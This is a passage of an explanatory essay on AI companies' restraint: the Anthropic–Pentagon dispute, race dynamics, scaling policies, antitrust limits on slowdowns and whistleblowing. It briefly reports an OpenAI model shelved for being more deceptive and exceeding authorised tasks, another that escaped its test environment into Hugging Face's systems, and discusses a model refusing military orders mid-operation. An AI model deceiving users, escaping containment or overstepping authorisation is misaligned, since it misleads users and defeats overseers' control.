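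The wording of the two laws explains most of the difference between the rulings, and the majority accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under Section 3252. But the wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about retaliation. Katsas and Rao concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic over the contract term, and noted that it had kept dealing with the company through years of public advocacy for AI safety. Lin, who was judging harsher measures, concluded that the contract term alone would not have led to them. Hegseth's order would have stopped a military contractor from using Claude for a civilian client's payroll, which is very hard to explain as a security precaution, while keeping Claude off the Pentagon's own systems is much easier to defend.

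Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it.

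### What the refusal cost, and what rivals agreed to

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

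Those billions were a forecast, and Lin suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, within a month. By September Anthropic said it had already lost billions of dollars in business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The appeals judges were sceptical. In April, when they declined to suspend the designation, they called the harm "relatively contained", as MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported. In September they noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. This suggests that Anthropic could survive a punishment that would ruin a smaller supplier, though Anthropic's refusal may still have hurt it, since its valuation might otherwise have risen further.

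The government's need for the technology also protected Anthropic. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Its published terms allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or the department's policy already required human control. After criticism, it added a term against deliberately using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. xAI and Google also agreed to lawful military use of their models on classified networks, despite "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter from Google and OpenAI employees. Anthropic had kept its own model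 out of two uses, but the Pentagon could still try other models for both.

### Who may set the limits

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still be uneasy about a company deciding how an army may fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither can dismiss Amodei. A future supplier might have worse judgement than Anthropic and forbid the military to defend an ally its founder disliked. Katsas wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the risks (quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Stanciuc 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its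 business. He objected to a company keeping control over lawful uses of its technology when the military depends on that company.

This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon end a contract, but nobody disputed that it could. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A seller's conditions amount to a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The argument gives much less support to punishing the company for saying no. It would be stronger if only one company could supply the technology, or if a model refused an order during an operation, when there was no time to replace it. Katsas and Rao were worried mainly about a refusal during an operation.

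Anthropic's side of the argument depends on how little a limit to "lawful" uses rules out. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched such data about Americans. Most people had little to fear from this while analysts had to read the records themselves, because there were too few analysts to read them all. AI could remove that protection without any change in the law. No US statute requires a person to approve each military strike, either. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it.

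The government's lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, so a company that agrees to all lawful uses is mostly agreeing to trust those lawyers.

But Anthropic's limits were weaker than the dispute made them look. The company could not see the military's prompts or directly observe how the military used Claude. It was willing to stop both uses, but it probably would not have known if the department had broken the contract. Claude might have refused some of the requests, but the appeals court treated that possibility as a security risk.

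Congress could settle much of this by deciding which uses are lawful. Hegseth sent its committees the notices that Section 3252 requires, but the notices did not describe any milder measures he had considered. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would write limits much like Anthropic's into law. Another Senate bill would deal with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Neither bill had become law when the appeals court ruled. The reporting bill could give legislators some of the information they lack, but only about uses that suppliers can see.

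### Qwest and the call records

Qwest, a telephone company that served 14 western states, had faced a similar choice a generation earlier. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect information about Americans' communications without court orders. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the agency records of their customers' calls, and that Qwest had refused. BellSouth and Verizon disputed the report, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had contracts with the NSA to hand over records in bulk. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed the refusal. He said that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant, learned that it did not and would not seek one, and concluded that handing over the records would be illegal.

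The complaint about unelected executives has much less force against Qwest than against Anthropic, because Nacchio was asking the government to follow existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that the law did not contain. Qwest's refusal may also have achieved more, since a company can obstruct a government more effectively when no competitor can supply what it holds. AT&T could not give the NSA the records of a call between two Qwest customers, but the Pentagon could get a language model from OpenAI.

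*USA Today* also reported that the NSA had hinted that Qwest might lose future classified work. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading. He claimed that the agency had withheld contracts because he refused to cooperate, but by his account this began at a meeting in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks. No court decided whether his claim was true.

Customers of the other carriers brought about 40 lawsuits. Congress ended most of them with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which passed the Senate by 69 votes to 28. Under the act, a judge had to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request that described the program as lawful and authorised by the president. Supporters argued that companies had helped in good faith during an emergency and should not be liable for the government's legal mistakes, or they might hesitate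 the next time. The point about blame is fair, but a company has to hesitate over such requests to act as a safeguard.

A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009. By then a secret court had approved the collection of call records, and the collection continued after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower system the following month. By then it had run for more than 13 years under one authority or another. The companies that cooperated had immunity for their part in its early years, and Congress had given Qwest nothing for refusing. An executive who knew that history would have good reason to think it safer to comply, even if a court might later find the program illegal.

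## Competitive pressure and the claim that someone else will do it

Competitive pressure is the loss a company or country expects if it shows restraint and its rivals do not. It can make people less willing to act against a harm even when they know about it, dislike it and have the authority to stop it. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its rivals accepted them. A company that expects its rivals to do this may not bother to refuse.

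### Why both companies rush

Imagine two companies that share a market worth $10 billion a year. Each can rush out its next model or wait until it has finished safety testing. If they move at the same speed, they earn $5 billion each. If only one rushes, it takes $9 billion and leaves the other $1 billion. But each company that rushes also costs both of them an expected $3 billion in accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. With these invented numbers, the results in billions of dollars are:

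| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 5, B 5 | A −2, B 6 |
| **A rushes** | A 6, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B waits, A earns $6 billion by rushing and $5 billion by waiting. If B rushes, A loses $1 billion by rushing and $2 billion by waiting. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both rush and lose $1 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the frontier AI companies, whose employees had complained of "intense competitive pressure" in a public statement.

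A binding rule can remove the dilemma. If rushing carries a fine of more than $1 billion, each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

Repeated competition can give companies a reason to wait even without a fine. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and A promises to wait as long as B does but to rush every year from then on if B rushes once. By rushing, B would gain $1 billion this year and lose $6 billion in every later year. B then does better by waiting if, after each year, the chance that the contest continues is more than one in seven. But if B thinks this year's model will win the market permanently, A's threat won't deter it.

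Verification helps because it shortens the time in which a company can profit from cheating. If A could see B starting to rush and immediately rush too, B would lose 1 by rushing instead of earning 6, so it would do better to hold back and earn 5.

The dilemma also depends on who bears the damage. Rushing wins a company $4 billion of the market whatever its rival does. The company would wait, even without an agreement, if it expected the damage from its own rushing to cost it more than $4 billion. But when criminals use a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

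### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut safety if the first to build a very powerful AI gained a decisive advantage. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

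A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

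*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

(If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.) The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, all these formulas together give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
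| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity *e* = 1, a team that leads the next by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

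This seems to contradict the case for verification, but the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Inspectors might avoid the problem by confirming that a rival was taking its promised precautions without revealing how good its AI models were.

In the model, the race ends when one team wins, and only that team can cause a disaster. Actual companies release new AI models every few months, and the company in third place could cause the disaster. The results are therefore a guide to how teams behave if they believe that the winner takes everything, but they are not evidence that this belief is true.

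### The replacement argument

Competitive pressure is about what restraint costs. According to the replacement argument, restraint also achieves nothing. An engineer can use this argument as easily as a chief executive:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. They will do it just as soon, as well and as cheaply.
3. My refusal will not change how anyone else behaves.
4. So my refusal will not reduce the harm.
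5. I have no reason to refuse unless it reduces the harm.

So I have no reason to refuse.

Someone else will often do the work, but not always. AT&T could not supply the call records that Qwest withheld.

The claim that a substitute will be just as good is weaker. A company that picked one engineer over other applicants presumably expected the others to do the job less well, and a replacement needs time to learn it. If a surveillance system would harm 1,000 people a month and a refusal delays it by three months, the refusal prevents 3,000 cases of harm even if someone else finishes the system. A new law or an election might also stop the system during the delay. But AI is making engineers easier to replace, since a model may do a task the same afternoon an engineer declines it. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code.

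Refusing can also make things worse if the substitute is less careful. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If George declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought George could still have good reason to decline, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. This is an objection to the fifth step of the argument, and anyone who judges actions only by their results will reject it. Dario Amodei's defence of building AI at all rests partly on a similar worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that holding back could mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

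Amodei also thinks that restraint influences others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to mention it to the companies they had turned down, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He is hardly a neutral witness, but there is at least one public example. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman then announced that OpenAI would also allow independent evaluators inside, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

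In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic encourages rivals by example to adopt its precautions, but also encourages them to race by competing for the lead. He added that neither company was giving evaluators quite the access it had promised.

The replacement argument can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose any of ten engineers could do a job, and each would refuse if refusing would stop it. If each expects another to accept, they may all accept.

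### What competition does to behaviour

Private garages in New York State test whether cars meet emissions limits, and a driver whose car fails can go to a different garage next time. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted prices, so leniency was one of the few ways garages could compete.

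The study is observational, so garages in crowded areas may have differed in other ways. Its findings are still worrying for AI policy, because the garages were supposed to be the safeguard. Auditors of AI models could face the same temptation if companies can choose their own auditors.

In the best-known experiment on the subject, *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany €10 if they would let a laboratory mouse be killed. About 46% of those who decided alone took the money. Others, as sellers, were each given charge of a mouse and bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, knowing that any deal would kill the mouse. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less, as were 76% of sellers in a market with several buyers and sellers. The mice were surplus animals that would have died without the experiment, so anyone who refused the money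 saved one.

Later work casts doubt on whether markets themselves caused the difference. The traders had faced the decision many times, while the people who decided alone had faced it once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, concluded that this repetition explained the effect. In another 2023 project, led by Christoph Huber, 45 research teams each designed their own experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. On average it did, but only slightly, and the effect varied a good deal between designs.

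Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) tested the replacement argument more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They put people in groups of eight and offered each person money to agree to the killing of eight mice. If even one person agreed, all eight mice died, so a refusal mattered only if the other seven also refused. If 46% of people would agree, as in the earlier experiment, the chance that all seven others refuse is 0.54^7, or about 1%. Significantly more people agreed than when each decided alone about a single mouse, and their beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. The same pattern appeared when the choice involved a charity instead of mice, and it grew stronger when people repeated the experiment.

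So people do act on the argument that someone else will do it anyway, at least when about €10 is at stake and the argument is nearly correct. It was nearly correct here because one willing person was enough to do all the harm. Software that needs forty specialists is different, because a few who refuse could delay or stop it. Engineers who know this should find the argument less tempting.

### Promises that depend on rivals

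Frontier AI companies publish policies on how they will handle severe risks, and can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, stating that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

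Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Its conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They are also easiest to meet when a rival has just released something dangerous, because a second dangerous system then seems to add little risk.

Anthropic made a stronger promise when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, saying it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The October 2024 version adopted the replacement argument by letting the company lower its safeguards if a rival was moving ahead without equivalent ones, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

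Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum, and dropped the promise to pause. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

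According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some of the old policy's requirements, including a high standard of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. But Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It promised to produce regular risk reports and to match a competitor's safety measures if they worked better and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still had an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

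In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended dropping its promise to pause as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic can reply that a company that pauses alone gets the worst result in the payoff table, so it was more honest to drop the promise than to keep one it would probably break. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that outsiders should not have relied on the promise.

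### A shelved model and a delayed one

Two later decisions show that competitive pressure does not always decide the outcome. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Anthropic launched a competing model the same day (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

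OpenAI gave up a flagship release just before its annual developer conference, so the decision was probably costly. But customers would also have hated the model's faults, since they don't want to pay for an assistant that lies about what it has done. OpenAI was under legal pressure too, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. It kept the underlying model for further training and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The case is good evidence that a company will hold back a product that is bad for its users, but much weaker evidence that it will hold back one that users like and that harms someone else.

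On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei considered six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

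The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Amodei's "substantial" and the group's estimate can both be right, because the company may give up six weeks of its lead over competitors even though the public gains less than a week.

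The 14-day wait may do more. If Anthropic keeps it while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

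Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out. Its author, though critical, still believed that something had moved, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

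### Agreeing to slow down

The obvious solution to the problem in the payoff table is for the companies to agree to wait. When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

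US antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, concluded that exemptions for joint research would only partly protect an agreement to slow AI development. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

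Lawyers disagree about how serious the danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quoted John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thought the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had developed safety tests together, delayed releases would have been only a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful.

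Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. The European Commission once fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could also use "safety" as cover for an agreement to spend less or keep out newcomers.

Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a joint slowdown, but companies can also use it as an excuse. It does not stop any of them from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on common safety standards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A federal law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

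Any limit would also need a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training. Companies could also game the measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

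### Competition with China

A law that bound every American company would still leave Chinese companies free. Alberto reported that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's government called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The payoff table for companies also applies to countries, but no court can fine a country for rushing.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt the usual assumption that China would continue at the same speed if America slowed down. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, but would be about 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American progress. These companies train their models on the outputs of American models, buy the same training material later for less, and copy proven methods. If American companies held new models back for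 six months, their Chinese rivals would have about six months' less progress to copy.

This applies best to delays in releasing models. Limits on computing power or research would shrink America's lead more, though ChinaTalk did not expect them to eliminate it. It is also somewhat uncertain how much China gains from copying, which American companies have recently made harder.

A slowdown of a few months therefore looks possible without China's agreement. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of America's lead, and would probably require an international deal. On that view, "China will do it anyway" is a serious objection to a ten-year delay, though a poor reason to refuse a six-month one.

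## Whistleblowing: how often it happens, what it achieves and what protects it

A company can reassign a task that an engineer refuses to do, but replacing an engineer who has told a regulator about a danger doesn't undo the disclosure. The argument that employees can be replaced is therefore much weaker against whistleblowing than against refusal. A whistleblower also doesn't need the power to stop a harmful use, as long as the person they tell has it.

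The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave the standard definition of whistleblowing in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). It occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. This includes practices that are wrong but legal, which most whistleblower laws leave out. It also includes reports made inside the company.

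Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders, usually in secret. Someone who leaks the release date of a new AI model exposes no wrongdoing. An employee who objects internally may only be arguing with managers who already know the facts. OpenAI employees, for example, warned executives that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, and the executives set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). People who resign with a public warning, as an Anthropic researcher did in September 2026, may give outsiders nothing specific to investigate. The categories overlap, since an employee who gives a journalist proof of fraud is both leaking and blowing the whistle.

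### How often insiders speak up

People greatly overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange told 149 students in Amsterdam that a sensory deprivation study could have frightening effects, then asked them to write an enthusiastic statement recruiting other students for it. The students could report the study to an ethics committee by putting an anonymous form in a mailbox. About 77% wrote the statement, 14% refused, and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% expected that they would write the statement, and 65% expected that they would report the study.

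Nobody in the experiment risked their job, so employees who fear dismissal might report even less often. But employees have weeks to think and may know that a product is already hurting people, which might make them more likely to report. The experiment is therefore better evidence that predictions about speaking up are unreliable than that employees in real companies would report at the same rate.

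*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of real cases, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds exposed by someone other than the company itself, employees revealed 17%, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main financial regulator, 7%. Employees exposed more of these frauds than auditors or the SEC, whose job was to find them, but they missed or kept quiet about most.

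Those percentages leave out frauds that nobody exposed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists estimated how many there are by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors and faced much closer scrutiny. If they had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them show how many normally stay hidden. The economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

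Together the two studies imply that employees publicly expose at most about 6% of large corporate frauds (0.17 × 1/3 ≈ 0.06). This estimate is rough because the studies used different samples, and it does not count frauds that ended after an employee complained internally. Even so, whistleblowing is far from a safeguard that works every time. Fraud is also illegal, and employees who see it usually know it is wrong, but they may disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous.

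### Retaliation and rewards

In 82% of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee who blew the whistle, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. These are the employees' own accounts, and whistleblowers who stayed anonymous may have fared better. But a colleague deciding whether to speak up would have heard mostly about the named cases.

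In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether the fear of losing income stops employees from reporting wrongdoing. American states raise their unemployment benefits at different times, and each increase makes dismissal a little less costly. Employees filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency after benefits rose. Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an AI engineer who stands to lose shares worth millions, but the finding suggests that a payment large enough to cover the loss might make a difference.

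Rewards can compensate whistleblowers for their losses, and they also appear to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep up to 30% of what the court recovers. The act often applies in health care because companies bill the government for treatment. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were much less likely. This gap is large, though other differences between the industries may explain part of it. The researchers found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits.

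The SEC has a similar programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties in successful cases worth more than $1 million. These programmes fund rewards with money recovered from companies that broke the law, so they offer no reward for reporting the release of a dangerous AI model if the release is legal. An AI company that lied to a government customer about a product's safety could still face a False Claims Act suit.

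### Volkswagen's nine years of silence

In 2006, engineers at Volkswagen realised that a new diesel engine could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides. They used software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen eventually put such software in about 11 million cars. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, the company admitted that some employees had objected in 2006 and that a manager had told them to carry on and not get caught.

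Outsiders discovered the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. The engineers published the results in May 2014, and California's regulators began asking questions. Volkswagen gave them false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, when the regulators were threatening not to approve the next year's models, an employee disobeyed instructions from supervisors and told the regulators about the software.

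One insider told the authorities, but only after nine years, when the company was nearly cornered. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the extra pollution in the United States alone would cause about 59 early deaths.

Volkswagen had employed outside lawyers since 2006 to take confidential reports from its staff. In November 2015 it promised most employees that they would keep their jobs if they reported what they knew about its emissions cheating by the end of the month. About 50 people came forward. Some may have known only small parts of what had happened, but the response suggests that fear had kept at least some people silent.

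Suppose that 50 people had known enough to report the fraud, and that each had a 5% chance of going to the authorities, independently of the others. The chance that none would report it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Yet they all stayed silent until regulators were closing in, which suggests that the individual chances were much lower than 5%, or that the same things kept everyone quiet, such as loyalty to the company and fear for their jobs. Having many employees doesn't reliably prevent a company from keeping a secret if they share the same reasons to stay silent.

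Outsiders can rent a car and measure its exhaust, and they can test a public chatbot in a similar way. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally or one that runs on a military network. In those cases there may be no outside tests like the ones the West Virginia engineers ran, and an insider would have to speak first.

### Why it worked at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. It began selling tests to the public in 2013, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that the company's own machines often gave wrong results and that staff were discarding inconvenient data. Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014 and received an insulting reply from her deputy. He had also written to New York State's laboratory regulator under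 a false name. Both employees left that spring.

The story became public only after a doctor who blogged about pathology passed his suspicions to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Shultz, Cheung and a former laboratory director gave Carreyrou the evidence. In September 2015 Cheung also wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and it sent inspectors that month. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October. In January 2016 the agency said the laboratory put patients in immediate danger, and in July it moved to revoke the laboratory's licence. Theranos cancelled two years of results from its own machines. A judge later sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison for defrauding investors.

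Whistleblowing stopped the harm in this case, but it took about two years from the first warnings, and patients went on receiving unreliable results during that time. Theranos hired private investigators and threatened to sue, and Shultz's parents reportedly spent more than $400,000 on his lawyers. A laboratory worker with poorer parents might have given in.

Shultz and Cheung had advantages that an AI engineer may lack. Everyone agrees that a blood test should give the right answer, so they could prove that the machines were failing. American law sets standards for medical laboratories, and an agency already had the power to shut one down. But they also needed a journalist, and the law usually protects employees much less when they talk to the press than when they talk to an agency.

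### Dangers that break no law

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no single whistleblower law for all workers. Federal employees are protected if they disclose a substantial and specific danger to the public. Private employees depend on separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report that someone has broken a law.

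AI safety warnings often fall outside all of these. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 a federal law has let employees disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

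Some whistleblowers who are worried about legal harms find a law that the company may have broken. Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal research, was worried mainly about harm to teenagers and the spread of hatred, much of which was legal. She told the SEC that Facebook had misled its investors about these harms. Her disclosures led to hearings within weeks and made many legislators want to act, but Congress still had not passed a broad law on children's online safety when its session ended in January 2025.

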